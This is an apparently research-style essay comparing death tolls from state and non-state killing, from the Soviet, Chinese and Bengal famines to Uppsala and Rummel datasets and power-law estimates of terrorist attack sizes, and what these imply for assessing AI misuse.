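An excess-death estimate gives the number of deaths but doesn't assign blame. In 2003 the legal scholar David Marcus proposed grading famine crimes by how culpable the officials were. His scheme had more influence on political scientists than on lawyers, according to the World Peace Foundation's *Social theory of genocidal starvation* (2025). A scale of this kind might have four degrees:

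- **Starvation as a weapon:** officials cut off food in order to kill people or break their resistance.
- **Continued requisition:** officials keep taking food although they know people are dying.
- **Reckless policy:** officials cause a famine by ignoring an obvious danger.
- **Failure to relieve:** officials could send food but don't send enough.

The German siege of Leningrad is a clear case of starvation as a weapon. The largest famines are harder to place.

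### Ukraine and the Soviet grain quotas

Nobody has found an order from Stalin to starve Ukraine. The historians R. W. Davies and Stephen Wheatcroft argue that Ukraine suffered badly because it was a grain region with bad weather, and that Soviet policy had no bias against Ukrainians as such.

Markevich and colleagues tested this explanation with data on 19 provinces in Russia, Ukraine and Belarus. Death rates by ethnic group don't exist, so they compared provinces with different shares of Ukrainians. Among provinces that were equally urban and grew the same amount of grain per person, those with a larger share of Ukrainians had higher death rates in 1933. The estimated gap between a wholly Ukrainian province and one with no Ukrainians was 51 deaths per 1,000 people. Grain production did not predict deaths, which is hard to reconcile with the bad-weather explanation.

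The same pattern appeared outside Ukraine, but not among other ethnic minorities or in the 1892 famine under the tsars. Markevich and colleagues calculate that if Ukrainians had died at the same rate as everyone else, famine deaths would have been 92% lower in Ukraine and 77% lower across the three republics.

Grain quotas account for about half of this effect. The state took a larger share of the harvest from Ukrainian areas, with a difference of 18 percentage points between a wholly Ukrainian province and one with no Ukrainians. After the 1932 harvest, rural Ukraine kept about 0.5 kilograms of grain per person per day, but people needed about 0.78. It would have had 1.01 kilograms if the state had taken none. The other republics grew enough to feed themselves without Ukrainian grain.

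Nineteen provinces is a small sample, and the share of Ukrainians in a province is only indirect evidence of who died there. The model also gives 1.5 million excess deaths in Ukraine, far below the demographers' lowest estimate, probably because so many deaths went unregistered. I trust its percentages more than its totals. Collectivisation seems to have mattered too. Broadstreet's *Stalin's Famine* describes earlier work in which Naumenko compared Ukrainian districts with similar weather and past productivity and found higher mortality in the more collectivised ones.

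The leaders' actions during the famine are the best evidence of their intentions. In January 1933 Moscow closed the borders of Ukraine and the North Caucasus to keep peasants from leaving. That May, when deaths peaked, Stalin accused the peasants of waging a "silent war" against the state. The Ukrainian famine was therefore at least a case of continued requisition, and the border closure brings it close to starvation as a weapon. Rummel counted it as democide from the start.

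### China's fixed quotas

Rural China as a whole kept enough food to prevent mass starvation. Meng and colleagues estimate that after the state took its share of the 1959 harvest, the countryside had an average of 2,329 calories per person per day, and that people needed about 804 to survive. Yet 1960 was the deadliest year of the famine. Some areas must have had far less than the average. In the 19 provinces studied, more people died where the land produced more grain per person.

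Meng and colleagues explain this by the way planners set grain quotas, which were fixed in advance from past harvests and took a larger share from productive regions. Suppose, with invented figures, that one province normally grows 300 kilograms per person and another grows 200, and that planners want to leave 180 in each. They set quotas of 120 and 20. Then both harvests fall by a fifth, to 240 and 160. If the quotas stay the same, the more productive province keeps 120 kilograms per person and the less productive one keeps 140.

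This mechanism accounts for an estimated 32% to 43% of the famine deaths, and it doesn't require anyone to have wanted them. The famine also struck the rural population that supported the party, and, unlike in the Soviet case, mortality varied little by ethnicity.

Ó Gráda gives a conflicting account of the famine's geography. He finds that it was worst in the poorest regions and in those with the biggest harvest shortfalls, though he warns that this depends on official harvest data. Policy still has a large role in both accounts, since the Great Leap itself helped reduce the harvest.

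The quotas might have changed sooner if accurate reports had reached Beijing. The party labelled 3.65 million officials as rightists in 1959 and 1960, and later admitted that 70% of the labels were wrong. Bernstein describes six cases in which local authorities intercepted letters to Mao and other leaders. In one, a county party secretary in Guizhou had the police withhold 100 letters. One of the intercepted letters to Mao reported mass starvation, and its author, a propaganda official, ended up doing hard labour. Meanwhile, the state seized a record 39.7% of the grain crop.

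The government also had food it could distribute. It ended the famine in 1961 by sending large amounts of grain to the countryside, using up 30 million tons of reserves.

The Chinese famine as a whole seems best described as the result of reckless policy. Many of the deaths in 1959 and 1960 were closer to the result of continued requisition, because local officials could see people starving. Bramall (*Agency and Famine in China's Sichuan Province, 1958–1962*, 2011) disputes the view that responsibility lies squarely with Mao and the central leadership, though he accepts that the leadership's zealotry contributed significantly. This matters less for a count of state killing than for a verdict on Mao, since county officials were also part of the state.

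### Bengal in 1943

The Bengal famine killed perhaps 2 to 3 million people under British rule. Japan's conquest of Burma had cut off rice imports, a cyclone and crop disease had damaged the harvest, and wartime spending had driven up prices. The economist Amartya Sen argued that the famine happened mainly because rural labourers could no longer afford food. Other scholars think the shortage itself was more serious than he allowed.

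The British had also removed boats and rice stocks from coastal districts to keep them from the Japanese, which made it harder to move food. As the famine grew, the government in London prioritized the war and refused much of the grain shipping that officials in India requested. The boat policy was arguably reckless, but most of the case against Britain concerns its failure to relieve the famine.

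Rummel's reasons for adding 50 million colonial deaths concern forced labour and do not include the Bengal famine. If failures to relieve famine were counted, Bengal alone could more than double his total of 2 million deaths for democracies.

### Famine and democracy

Sen claimed that no famine had ever occurred in a functioning democracy. Newspapers report hunger early, and a government that ignores it can lose the next election. His main example is India, which had famines under British rule but, after independence, none on the scale of the Bengal famine. The people starving in Bengal could not vote in the elections for the government in London, so the case fits his explanation even though Britain was a democracy at home. Spencer (2005), in *Democide and Democracy*, cites the claim alongside Rummel's finding that democracies murder fewer people.

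Possible exceptions include a drought in the Indian state of Maharashtra in the early 1970s, which may have killed about 100,000 people, and hunger in Malawi in 2002, which killed at least several hundred under an elected government. Defenders of the claim can reply that these were not full famines, or that Malawi's democracy did not function well, but each such reply narrows what the claim predicts. Most long-standing democracies are also rich, and rich countries rarely have famines under any system of government.

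A state can prevent famine without elections. China has had no famine since 1961. According to Meng and colleagues, the state cut its share of the grain harvest from almost 30% in 1960 to about 10% by 1965, and kept it below 20% for the next two decades.

Sen and his co-author Jean Drèze noted that democracy in India did much less to end ordinary hunger and disease than to prevent famine. They calculated that India's normal death rate was so much higher than China's that the difference amounted to more deaths every eight years than the Chinese famine had caused. Anyone who treats every failure to provide relief as state killing would have to consider those deaths too, and the category would soon include most deaths from poverty.

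### What these deaths imply about AI

Most of the Chinese famine deaths came from a bad policy that nobody could stop and from reports that never reached top leaders, not from a plan to kill, so they are not a direct precedent for AI-enabled state abuse. Adding 38 million of these deaths to the historical total doesn't show that governments are more likely to use AI for massacres.

China's Great Leap Forward famine is better evidence about what happens when a government represses its critics. The campaign against rightists made the famine worse by making officials afraid to report the truth. A government that used AI to silence critics could cause deaths in the same way without intending any. AI might also give rulers better information, but that might not prevent deaths, since Stalin's government knew about the hunger in Ukraine and kept taking grain.

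### How much the totals change

The number of famine deaths that count as state killing depends on how far down the scale one sets the cutoff. The table covers only the three famines discussed above, and each row includes the deaths from the rows before it.

| Lowest degree of responsibility counted | Famines included | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Starvation as a weapon | Ukraine, if one accepts that intent | 0 to 3.9 million |
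| Continued requisition | The whole Soviet famine | 5 to 10.8 million |
| Reckless policy | China added | about 22 to 56 million |
| Failure to relieve | Bengal added | about 24 to 59 million |

Counting famine deaths as state killing raises the death toll most in China, where the evidence of intent is weakest. Even so, adding Rummel's 38 million Chinese famine deaths to his table for 1900 to 1987 has a modest effect on the comparison with non-state groups, raising the ratio of government to non-state killings from 326 to about 400.

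The ratio would change much more if non-state groups were held responsible for indirect deaths in the same way. Inside Justice's *Famine and International Criminal Law Under the Rome Statute* notes that rebels have also starved civilians deliberately. Yet lists of terrorist attacks generally include only the people killed in each attack, not those who later die of hunger or disease.

The war in the Democratic Republic of Congo shows how large the omission could be. Econlib (2010) quotes a Reuters report on a survey that attributed 5.4 million deaths in nearly a decade to war, disease and malnutrition. Critics argue that the survey assumed too low a normal death rate, the same objection Ó Gráda makes to Dikötter. Both governments and rebel groups fought in the war, and if the rebels were responsible for a tenth of those deaths, that would be 540,000 people, slightly more than Rummel's non-state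 total for 1900 to 1987. The war came after the period his table covers, but adding that many deaths to his non-state total would cut the ratio from about 400 to about 200.

Indirect deaths matter for AI misuse too. An attack on a power grid might kill few people at first and many more later, as hospitals and water supplies failed, so a count of immediate deaths would leave out most of the harm.

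Counting indirect deaths also requires deciding who caused them, which can be difficult. During Somalia's famine of 2011, which killed roughly 260,000 people, the Islamist group al-Shabaab banned many aid agencies from the areas it controlled. Many governments list al-Shabaab as a terrorist organisation, but it also ruled territory, so Rummel's definition would count any deaths it caused there as state killing.

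## Killing by non-state groups, and where a group becomes a government

Deciding whether to treat a group like al-Shabaab as a government matters a great deal because Rummel's non-state total is so small. Such decisions also help explain why two widely used counts of killing by non-state groups in 2025 differ more than twelvefold.

### Counting terrorist attacks

The Global Terrorism Database, compiled by researchers at the University of Maryland, defines terrorism as the threatened or actual use of illegal force by a non-state actor to attain a political, economic, religious or social goal through fear, coercion or intimidation. This definition excludes all acts by governments and their agents.

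The database lists more than 200,000 terrorist attacks since 1970. They had killed roughly 480,000 people by the end of 2020, or a little under 10,000 a year. That total includes attackers, who made up more than a quarter of the dead in 2019, and leaves out 1993, because the records for that year were lost in an office move. It is about the same as the number of deaths Rummel attributes to all groups with no identifiable regime between 1900 and 1987.

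Most attacks kill a few people or nobody. These are some of the deadliest:

| Attack | People killed | Did the group behind it govern territory? |
|---|---|---|
| September 11 attacks, United States, 2001 | 2,977 | No |
| Camp Speicher massacre of air force cadets, Iraq, 2014 | about 1,700 | Yes (Islamic State) |
| Hamas-led attack on Israel, 2023 | about 1,200 | Yes (Gaza) |
| Mogadishu truck bombing, Somalia, 2017 | nearly 600 | Yes (al-Shabaab, which never claimed it) |
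| Beslan school siege, Russia, 2004 | over 330 | No |
| Air India Flight 182, 1985 | 329 | No |

Al-Qaeda, which carried out the September 11 attacks, had camps in Afghanistan but governed nobody. The next three attacks came from organisations that ruled large populations, so Rummel could have counted their unarmed victims as victims of government.

The usual source for recent years is the Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Terrorism Index 2026*, which draws on a commercial database called TerrorismTracker. It counts 5,582 deaths from terrorism in 2025, in 2,944 attacks. That is the fewest deaths since the series began in 2007, and about half the peak of 10,882 in 2015. The Maryland database has more than 38,000 deaths for 2015, so even two terrorism databases can differ by a factor of three or four.

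Only 1% of terrorism deaths in 2025 occurred outside countries affected by conflict, and the West had 57. Many of the deaths in the index come from insurgents fighting an army, and those don't belong in a count of non-state attacks on civilians. Half of the twenty deadliest attacks hit soldiers or military positions, including the worst one, in which jihadists killed 120 soldiers in Burkina Faso. Of the 846 people who died in terrorist attacks in that country, 643 were soldiers or police and 157 were civilians.

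### The Uppsala count

The Uppsala Conflict Data Program at Uppsala University in Sweden counts killings by governments and by armed groups in the same category, one-sided violence. The *UCDP One-sided Violence Codebook* (Pettersson, 2026) defines this as the use of armed force against civilians, by a government or a formally organised group, that kills at least 25 people in a year. A formally organised group is any non-governmental group that has announced a name and uses armed force. The government is whichever party controls the capital.

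One-sided violence killed around 76,500 people in 2025, more than in any year since 1994, according to *UCDP*, Uppsala University's announcement of the latest figures from its conflict data programme. The 2024 figure was 14,200. Rustad (2026), in *Conflict Trends*, a Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) report based on the same data, attributes almost 5,900 of the 2025 deaths to governments. Non-state groups therefore killed about 70,600 civilians, or 92% of the total. The state killings included massacres in Syria and the shooting of protesters after Tanzania's election, according to Therese Pettersson, who leads the Uppsala programme, in NPR's *Global violence reaches record levels due to war and attacks on civilians*.

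Most of the non-state deaths come from one city, El Fasher, which was the Sudanese army's last stronghold in Darfur, in western Sudan. The Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary force at war with the army since 2023, besieged the city for 18 months and captured it on 26 October 2025. RSF fighters then massacred the people still there.

The Institute for Economics & Peace's terrorism index gives Sudan a score of 0, lower than Iceland's. According to *Mapped*, Mappr's summary of the index, its exclusions include cartel violence that is only about money and conflicts between organised armies. The Rapid Support Forces (RSF) are an army fighting another army, so their massacres don't count as terrorism. Excluding violence for profit could matter in other years. *Organized violence 1989–2024, and the challenges of identifying civilian victims* (Davies, Pettersson and colleagues, 2025) attributes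 the rise in one-sided violence in 2024 partly to widespread killings by non-state groups in Haiti, where gangs control most of the capital.

The terrorism index is the smaller count, but it includes some deaths that Uppsala's one-sided data omit. For example, it counts the 15 people killed by two gunmen at Bondi Beach in Australia in December 2025, whereas Uppsala leaves them out because the toll is below 25. Lone attackers hardly ever reach that threshold, so the Uppsala figures contain almost nothing about them, even though they feature in many scenarios of AI misuse.

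### How many people died in El Fasher?

The 2025 total depends heavily on a massacre that nobody has been able to investigate properly. PRIO puts the number of civilians killed in it in the tens of thousands, but other counts are far lower. CSIS's *The Sudan War in 10 Charts* gives more than 6,000 deaths in the first three days but no final total. ACLED, which logs reports of political violence around the world, found reports of over 1,300 civilian deaths in the first week and called its count conservative. The UK Home Office cites a United Nations figure of 11,300 civilian deaths for the whole of Sudan in 2025.

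The low figures are mostly counts of reported deaths, and the killers controlled the city and its mass graves, so the true toll seems likely to be well above 6,000. But Pettersson told NPR that figures for wars as intense as Sudan's usually change as better information arrives, and this one could fall a lot.

Even after a large revision, non-state groups would probably still have killed more civilians than governments did in 2025. If the entire increase in one-sided deaths since 2024, about 62,300, were a mistake, non-state groups would still have killed roughly 8,300 civilians, compared with 5,900 for governments. ACLED's *What's driving conflict today?*, which uses different rules and a much lower figure for the RSF, attributes 59% of civilian deaths in 2025 to non-state groups and mobs.

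### State and non-state totals since 1989

A ratio based on a single year is unreliable, because one genocide can account for much of the killing over several decades. Uppsala's data on one-sided violence begin in 1989, and Our World in Data's *Millions have died in conflicts since the Cold War* (2024, since updated) puts the total up to 2025 at about 1.3 million deaths. It gives 800,000 conflict deaths for Rwanda alone, nearly all of them in the 1994 genocide.

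*Military Capacity and State-perpetrated Killings during Internal Conflicts* (Chae 2025), which also uses Uppsala data, reports that states killed 976,843 civilians and rebels killed 528,995 up to 2022. The table extends these totals to 2025 by assuming that non-state groups did three-quarters of the killing in 2023 and 2024. The numbers for those two years are small enough that the assumption hardly matters.

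| Count | Killed by governments | Killed by non-state groups | Government killings per non-state killing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rummel, 1900–1987 | 168.7 million | 0.5 million | 326 |
| Uppsala, 1989–2025 | about 990,000 | about 620,000 | 1.6 |
| Uppsala, 1989–2025, without Rwanda | about 190,000 | about 620,000 | 0.3 |
| Uppsala, 2025 only | 5,900 | 70,600 | 0.08 |

The middle rows have a problem. Together they imply about 1.6 million deaths, which is 300,000 more than Our World in Data's total. Some of Chae's figures must be too high, or must follow a different rule. If the whole excess is on the non-state side, the non-state total falls to about 310,000. That is still more than one and a half times what governments killed outside Rwanda. The excess can't all be on the government side, because that would leave governments with fewer deaths than Rwanda had by itself. (Taking all 800,000 Rwandan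 deaths away from the government column goes slightly too far, since rebels and battles caused some of them.)

Since 1989, governments have killed more civilians than rebels have only if the count includes the Rwandan genocide, which lasted about a hundred days. In most years rebels kill more civilians than governments do, but in a few terrible years a government kills more than all the rebels of a generation. Leaving Rwanda out shows what ordinary years look like, but the result shouldn't be treated as the true ratio, because people who worry about states are worried about the terrible years.

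### What the Uppsala rules leave out

Part of the fall from 326 to 1.6 occurs because Uppsala excludes several kinds of killing that made up most of Rummel's total.

Uppsala doesn't count a death as one-sided violence if a government kills the person in a prison or another government building. This rule would exclude the deaths in Stalin's camps and almost all the executions in his Great Terror. It also excludes more recent killings. Amnesty International estimated that Syria's government hanged between 5,000 and 13,000 prisoners at Saydnaya prison between 2011 and 2015. The upper figure is more than twice the number of deaths from one-sided violence that Uppsala attributed to all the world's governments in 2025.

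The rule also treats governments and rebel groups unequally, because Pettersson defines custody as being held by the government of a state. Shooting captives in one's own jail therefore counts as one-sided violence when a rebel group does it, but not when a government does.

Uppsala also leaves out deaths from hunger and disease. Any comparison that does this excludes the Soviet and Chinese famines and, since 1989, the North Korean famine of the 1990s, which probably killed several hundred thousand people. Counting that famine as state killing could again raise the government total above the non-state total, even without Rwanda. But the non-state total also omits deaths from starvation in El Fasher, which the RSF starved for a year and a half before attacking.

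Civilians who die in attacks on armed opponents fall into a separate category, battle-related deaths, which also includes soldiers and totaled about 153,000 in 2025. Most of the civilians killed by bombing in Gaza are in this category. Rummel's definition would count any of those killings that were deliberate or reckless.

Governments can also keep killings out of their own totals by having other groups carry them out. Chae cites a warning from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute that an apparent fall in killing by government forces may reflect its "outsourcing" to loosely affiliated militias. If researchers can't prove a militia's link to the government, they count the deaths as non-state.

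Rummel's 326 and Uppsala's 1.6 therefore measure different things. Rummel's rules suit studying everything a government does to people in its power, which is close to what AI-enabled state abuse means. Uppsala's rules are better for comparing how governments and rebels behave in a war.

### Five hard cases

Rummel counted killings by a de facto government, meaning a rebel group or warlord that rules territory without being the recognised government. Uppsala does not accept this category. Its rules recognise a government that controls the capital, or one that controls territory no recognised government is still claiming. Applying both sets of rules to the same killings gives these results:

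| Killing | Uppsala's rules | Rummel's definition | Terrorism databases |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Fasher, 2025 | Non-state | Government | Left out of the Global Terrorism Index |
| Civilians killed by Islamic State where it ruled | Non-state | Government | Terrorism |
| Camp Speicher, 2014 | Left out, because the victims belonged to the armed forces | Government | Terrorism |
| Rwanda, 1994 | Government | Government | Mostly left out |
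| Partition of India, 1947 | Before the data begin | Government only where officials took part or knowingly let it happen | Before the data begin |

**El Fasher.** The Rapid Support Forces (RSF) have been both a government force and a non-state group. UCDP traces the RSF to the Janjaweed, Arab militias that Sudan's government armed in 2003 to put down a rebellion in Darfur. The government turned them into an official force in 2013, and in 2017 it recognised that force as a military body under the presidency, separate from the army. The RSF's commander, known as Hemedti, helped lead coups in 2019 and 2021 and served as deputy head of state in between. In April 2023 he went to war with the army.

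UCDP's *Government of Sudan* counts killings by government-affiliated militias in Darfur from 2003 to 2007 as the government's own. Members of an organisation that grew out of those militias carried out the 2025 killings in the same region, but those killings are in the non-state column.

By then the RSF also claimed to be a government. In February 2025 it formed the Sudan Founding Alliance with other armed groups and signed a charter for a "transitional peace government". The Jamestown Foundation's *RSF Establishes Rival Government as Sudan's War Spirals* describes the result as a parallel state in western Sudan. The army's claim to be the government was also imperfect, since the RSF had held most of Khartoum, the capital, until the army retook it in March 2025.

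By Rummel's definition, El Fasher was a killing by a de facto government. If we use the 62,300 increase in deaths as a rough stand-in for the massacre and reclassify it, governments would account for about 68,200 killings in 2025 and non-state groups for 8,300. The ratio would change from twelve non-state killings for every government killing to eight government killings for every non-state one.

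Between 2014 and 2017 Islamic State ruled millions of people in Iraq and Syria, with courts, taxes and a police force. Iraq and Syria never gave up their claims to the land, so under Uppsala's rules Islamic State was always a non-state group. Under Rummel's definition it was a government wherever it ruled. Harff also found "government" too narrow a category for her data on genocide. She called such groups "contending authorities" and admitted that including them causes real problems for statistics built around states.

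The Camp Speicher massacre, among the deadliest terrorist attacks ever recorded, is even harder to classify. The cadets killed there were unarmed prisoners, so their deaths are democide by Rummel's definition. But they were also members of the security forces, so Uppsala's definition does not count them as civilians.

The two approaches agree on Rwanda. Soldiers did much of the killing in 1994, but so did militias such as the Interahamwe and ordinary villagers with machetes. UCDP's *Government of Rwanda* treats the army, the Presidential Guard and the militias as parts of one government until the regime fell that July. The country's leaders had ordered the killing, and the killers used roadblocks and lists of names. The Global Terrorism Database still includes one massacre from the genocide, at Gikoro, and attributes it to Hutu extremists. It killed about 1,180 people, which would put it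 near the top of any list of terrorist attacks by death toll.

The rebels who overthrew the regime also changed category, from non-state group to government, in July 1994. When their soldiers killed over 4,000 people in the Kibeho refugee camp in 1995, Uppsala therefore counted it as state killing.

**The partition of India.** When British India split into two countries in 1947, Hindus, Muslims and Sikhs killed one another in large numbers. Estimates range from 200,000 to 2 million deaths. Many of the killers belonged to crowds or local bands, some of which included former soldiers, and the forces of a few princely states joined in. The new governments were only weeks old and could not have stopped most of the killing. Rummel's definition of democide excludes deaths that no official caused or knowingly allowed. Uppsala's rules would also exclude many of the partition deaths, because they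 don't count an unnamed crowd as an organised group. Yet even a fairly low estimate of 500,000 deaths would be about as large as Rummel's entire non-state total for 1900 to 1987.

Afghanistan is a simpler example. *What is the Global Terrorism Index?*, from the Institute for Economics & Peace, attributes a 9% fall in terrorism deaths in 2022 to the Taliban's change from terror group to state actor. Outside Afghanistan, terrorism deaths rose by 4%.

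### Legal status, territory or size

The argument's second premise, that state and non-state killing can be cleanly separated, mostly holds for Rummel's period. Hitler, Stalin and Mao (after 1949) led governments by any definition, and the ratio of state to non-state killing stays large even if Mao's guerrillas count as non-state. The premise does not hold for the period since 1989, because which side killed more, and by how much, depends on how one classifies a handful of organisations.

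An organisation's legal status is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. Sudan's Rapid Support Forces did not become more or less dangerous when they stopped being part of the state, and neither did the Taliban when they took Kabul, although power over the whole country gave the Taliban more people to harm.

Control of territory is a better guide. Killing tens of thousands of people has so far required keeping them from leaving, finding them and having enough time to kill them. The RSF surrounded El Fasher before it attacked. Rwanda's government had officials in every district who knew their neighbours. Al-Qaeda killed about 3,000 people in its worst attack without ruling a population, and no group in that position has come close since.

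Most organisations that control territory do not massacre the people in it. Somaliland broke away from Somalia in 1991 and has governed itself since, with almost no international recognition, and it has carried out no killing on the scale of El Fasher. Gaining territory can also lead a group to kill fewer civilians. In Burkina Faso, civilian deaths from terrorism fell from 996 in 2024 to 157 in 2025, while attacks on soldiers became deadlier. The Institute for Economics & Peace thinks jihadists in the region are killing fewer civilians because they want the support of people in areas they have recently taken. The jihadists have also begun to blockade cities, however, and these figures would not include deaths from a blockade.

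A group's size is harder to separate from its control of territory, because groups with tens of thousands of fighters nearly always hold some. The best evidence on military strength concerns governments. Chae compared 60 governments fighting 195 rebel groups between 1990 and 2011, and found that military strength was associated with more killing of civilians in autocracies and less in democracies. It was also associated with more killing when the victims came from an ethnic group shut out of power, whatever the type of regime. Whether a strong army protects civilians or kills them seems to depend on whether the killing would hurt its leaders politically.

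The second premise is therefore more defensible if it compares organisations that control a population with those that do not. The killings in El Fasher and the crimes of Islamic State then fall in the same category as killings by governments, and the gap between the two categories is wide again, even for recent decades. But the premise no longer singles out governments, so an argument against leaving powerful AI with states would apply just as much to letting the RSF have it.

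Limits on public access to AI might not keep an armed group from getting it, because a foreign sponsor can supply things that no private buyer could get. The Jamestown Foundation reports that Sudan's Rapid Support Forces have surface-to-air missiles from the Wagner Group, a Russian military company with close ties to the Kremlin.

Territory may also matter less in future, because someone who releases a contagious disease does not need to hold a city, as an army does, to kill most of the people in it.

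## From death tolls to base rates

By Rummel's estimate, the Khmer Rouge killed more than 31% of Cambodia's population in less than four years, and none of the other governments that killed a million or more came close to that rate. His total for the Soviet Union is about thirty times as high as his total for the Khmer Rouge, but the Soviet government lasted seven decades and ruled well over 100 million people, while Cambodia had about 7 million.

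### Choosing a denominator

The simplest option is to divide the death toll by the number of years. Rummel's estimate of 169 million killings between 1900 and 1987 comes to about 1.9 million a year. That figure measures the harm worldwide but not the risk from any particular government.

Dividing death tolls by the number of people ruled gives a better measure. By Rummel's yearly rates, the average totalitarian regime was 40 times as deadly as the average democracy, whereas totalitarian regimes' total death toll was 69 times that of democracies.

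Another option is the country-year, meaning one country observed for one year. According to The Monkey Cage's *A new project wants to forecast mass killings before they happen* (2015), the world can expect one or more new episodes of mass killing each year. With about 195 countries, that is at least one per 195 country-years, or roughly a 23% chance for an average country over fifty years. Few countries have an average risk, and an episode counts once however many people die in it.

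Armed groups have no good equivalent of the country-year. Uppsala's threshold of 25 deaths a year excludes groups that kill nobody, while a count of country-years includes peaceful countries such as Iceland. Deaths per listed group would make armed groups look more dangerous than governments, partly because of how researchers compile the lists.

A different approach is to count the population that attackers might come from. *How big are risks from non-state actors?* (rosehadshar, 2022), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, divides the average number of attacks per year in the Global Terrorism Database from 2010 to 2019 by the size of various populations.

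| Population | Attacks per million people per year |
|---|---|
| Northern Irish nationalists | 57 |
| Northern Irish unionists | 8 |
| World | 1.45 |
| People in the UK who call themselves right-wing | 0.6 |
| UK Muslims | 0.5 |
| The West | 0.3 |
| US vegans | 0.1 |
| Active US environmentalists | 0.01 |

The highest rate is several thousand times the lowest, but a group's rate depends heavily on who counts as a member. Republicans in Northern Ireland carried out about 25 attacks a year, which is 57 per million nationalists, or 262 per million people who told a survey that they had a lot of sympathy with republican violence. rosehadshar warns that the groups aren't directly comparable and that the estimates of their size are often poor.

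These rates could help estimate AI misuse. If a billion people had access to a dangerous model and attacked at the Western rate, they would carry out about 300 attacks a year. But most terrorist attacks kill nobody, and very few attackers want to kill as many people as possible. Estimating the risk of a catastrophe requires the rate among those few, which nobody has measured.

### The choice of period

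The ratio of government to non-state killing falls from 326 in Rummel's data to about 1.6 in Uppsala's data since 1989. To show which kind of killing changed, the table converts both counts to rates, assuming an average world population of 2.7 billion for the earlier period and 6.7 billion for the later one.

| Count | Killed by governments per year | Per million people | Killed by non-state groups per year | Per million people |
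|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rummel, 1900–1987 | 1.9 million | 710 | 5,900 | 2.2 |
| Uppsala, 1989–2025 | 27,000 | 4 | 17,000 | 2.5 |

The non-state rate per person hardly changed, and may have fallen, since Uppsala's non-state total could be too high by half. Almost all of the change is a fall in the government rate. Some of that fall comes from Uppsala's narrower rules, but Rummel's own figures also fall. Extending his count to 1999 added about 5 million deaths, or some 400,000 a year for the last twelve years of the century, which is less than a quarter of the earlier rate.

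Over the whole century, governments killed more than 170 people for each person killed by anyone else, even if non-state groups killed another half a million people between 1988 and 1999, which would double their total. Governments therefore look far more dangerous than non-state groups in a count that starts in 1900, but the two are fairly close when the count starts in 1989.

Thirty-seven years is a short time in which to look for rare disasters, even if the recent period most resembles the present. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) compiles 565 conflicts since AD 1, including the killings under Stalin and Mao. Conflicts that killed at least 5 million people came 93 years apart on average. If they arrive at random, the chance of 37 years passing without one is about two in three. Scaling old tolls up to today's world population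 shortens the average wait to 35 years and lowers that chance to about one in three. On either calculation, a few decades without such a conflict are weak evidence that governments have become safer.

### How many independent cases?

Rummel's 1994 total falls from 169 million deaths to 72 million without the Soviet Union and communist China. Fifteen regimes killed over 151 million people, or 89% of the total, and the other 204 regimes and groups killed the remaining 18 million. The average is about 770,000 deaths per regime or group, but at most about twenty of the 219 killed that many.

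One can measure this concentration by squaring each regime's share of the deaths, adding the squares, and dividing 1 by the sum. The result would be 10 for ten regimes with equal tolls, and it is about 5 for Rummel's 219 regimes and groups.

Even 5 is generous, because the largest killers influenced one another. Moscow helped found the Chinese Communist Party, so one could treat the Soviet and Chinese governments as a single case, which lowers the score to about 3. Treating all communist governments as one case lowers it to a little over 2. The German killings happened largely within a world war that also gave Japan and the Croatian fascists the opportunity to kill. Rummel observed that most democide happens during or just after a war or revolution.

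Three cases in a century are too few to estimate the long-run frequency precisely. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.6 to 9 per century.

### Heavy tails

Both death tolls also have a heavy tail, meaning that a few extreme events account for much of the total. Researchers often describe such a tail with a power law:

P(X ≥ x) = (x/x0)^(−a)

Here X is the number of deaths in an event, x0 is the threshold above which the formula applies, and a sets how quickly large events become rare. A smaller a means a heavier tail. (Many papers report the exponent of the probability density instead, which is a + 1. All the values below are a.)

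If a is 1.4, events at least 1,000 times as large as the threshold make up 1,000^(−1.4), or about 0.006%, of events above the threshold, but 1,000^(−0.4), or about 6%, of expected deaths. With a threshold of 10 deaths, these would be attacks that kill at least 10,000 people. A record of 1,000 attacks above the threshold has about a 6% chance of including at least one. So the average of such a record will usually be too low, because the record is unlikely to include any of the largest attacks.

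The average becomes less stable as a approaches 1. When event size rises tenfold, frequency falls by a factor of 10^a. Events between 100 and 1,000 times the threshold therefore contribute 10^(1−a) times as many expected deaths as events between 10 and 100 times the threshold. At a = 1.4, each tenfold band adds about 40% as much as the band before it, so the total approaches a finite limit. At a = 1, every band adds the same amount, and below 1 each band adds more than the last, so in both cases the total grows without limit.

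When a is above 1, the mean is x0 × a/(a − 1), which is 3.5 times the threshold x0 at a = 1.4, 11 times at 1.1, and 101 times at 1.01. When a is 1 or below, the mean is infinite. Real death tolls are finite because they can't exceed the world's population. In practice, an infinite mean implies that the average of past events is likely to keep rising as the record gets longer, because eventually one new event outweighs much of what came before.

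### The size of terrorist attacks

In *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007) fitted a power law to 9,101 deadly attacks between 1968 and 2006. The average attack killed about four people and the worst killed 2,749. For attacks with at least 12 deaths, the exponent a was 1.38. They also adapted an existing model of where terrorism occurs to test whether political and economic conditions could predict how many people an attack would kill. The model never predicted as many as ten deaths for a single attack.

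Rich countries had fewer attacks, but the distribution of casualties had a heavier tail. Clauset and colleagues found an a of 1.02 ± 0.09 there, counting both the injured and the dead, which is too close to 1 to tell whether the mean is finite. For chemical and biological attacks, a was only 0.5. This is the most worrying figure for AI misuse, but it comes from 19 attacks, and Clauset and colleagues note that the database overstates the casualties in the largest, the sarin attack on the Tokyo subway.

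Estimates of extinction risk can depend heavily on the exponent. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* uses 0.5 for chemical and biological attacks and extends the curve to attacks that kill more than 5 billion people, which gives a probability of 0.000014 per attack. With one attack a year and a one-in-ten chance that such a death toll leads to extinction, the annual extinction risk is about 1.4 in a million. The paper calls this model "naive". If the exponent were 1.4, as for terrorism in general, the probability per attack would be about 500 million times smaller. Both exponents fit past attacks tolerably well, but neither was estimated from attacks anywhere near that size.

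In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2013) asked whether an attack as large as that of September 11 was to be expected. They took 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007, removed September 11, and drew 10,000 random resamples of the rest. They fitted each resample with a power law and with two curves that eventually fall off faster, then used each fit to calculate the chance of at least one attack that large during the forty years.

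| Curve | Chance of an attack as large as September 11, 1968–2007 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, threshold estimated | 35% | 18–67% |
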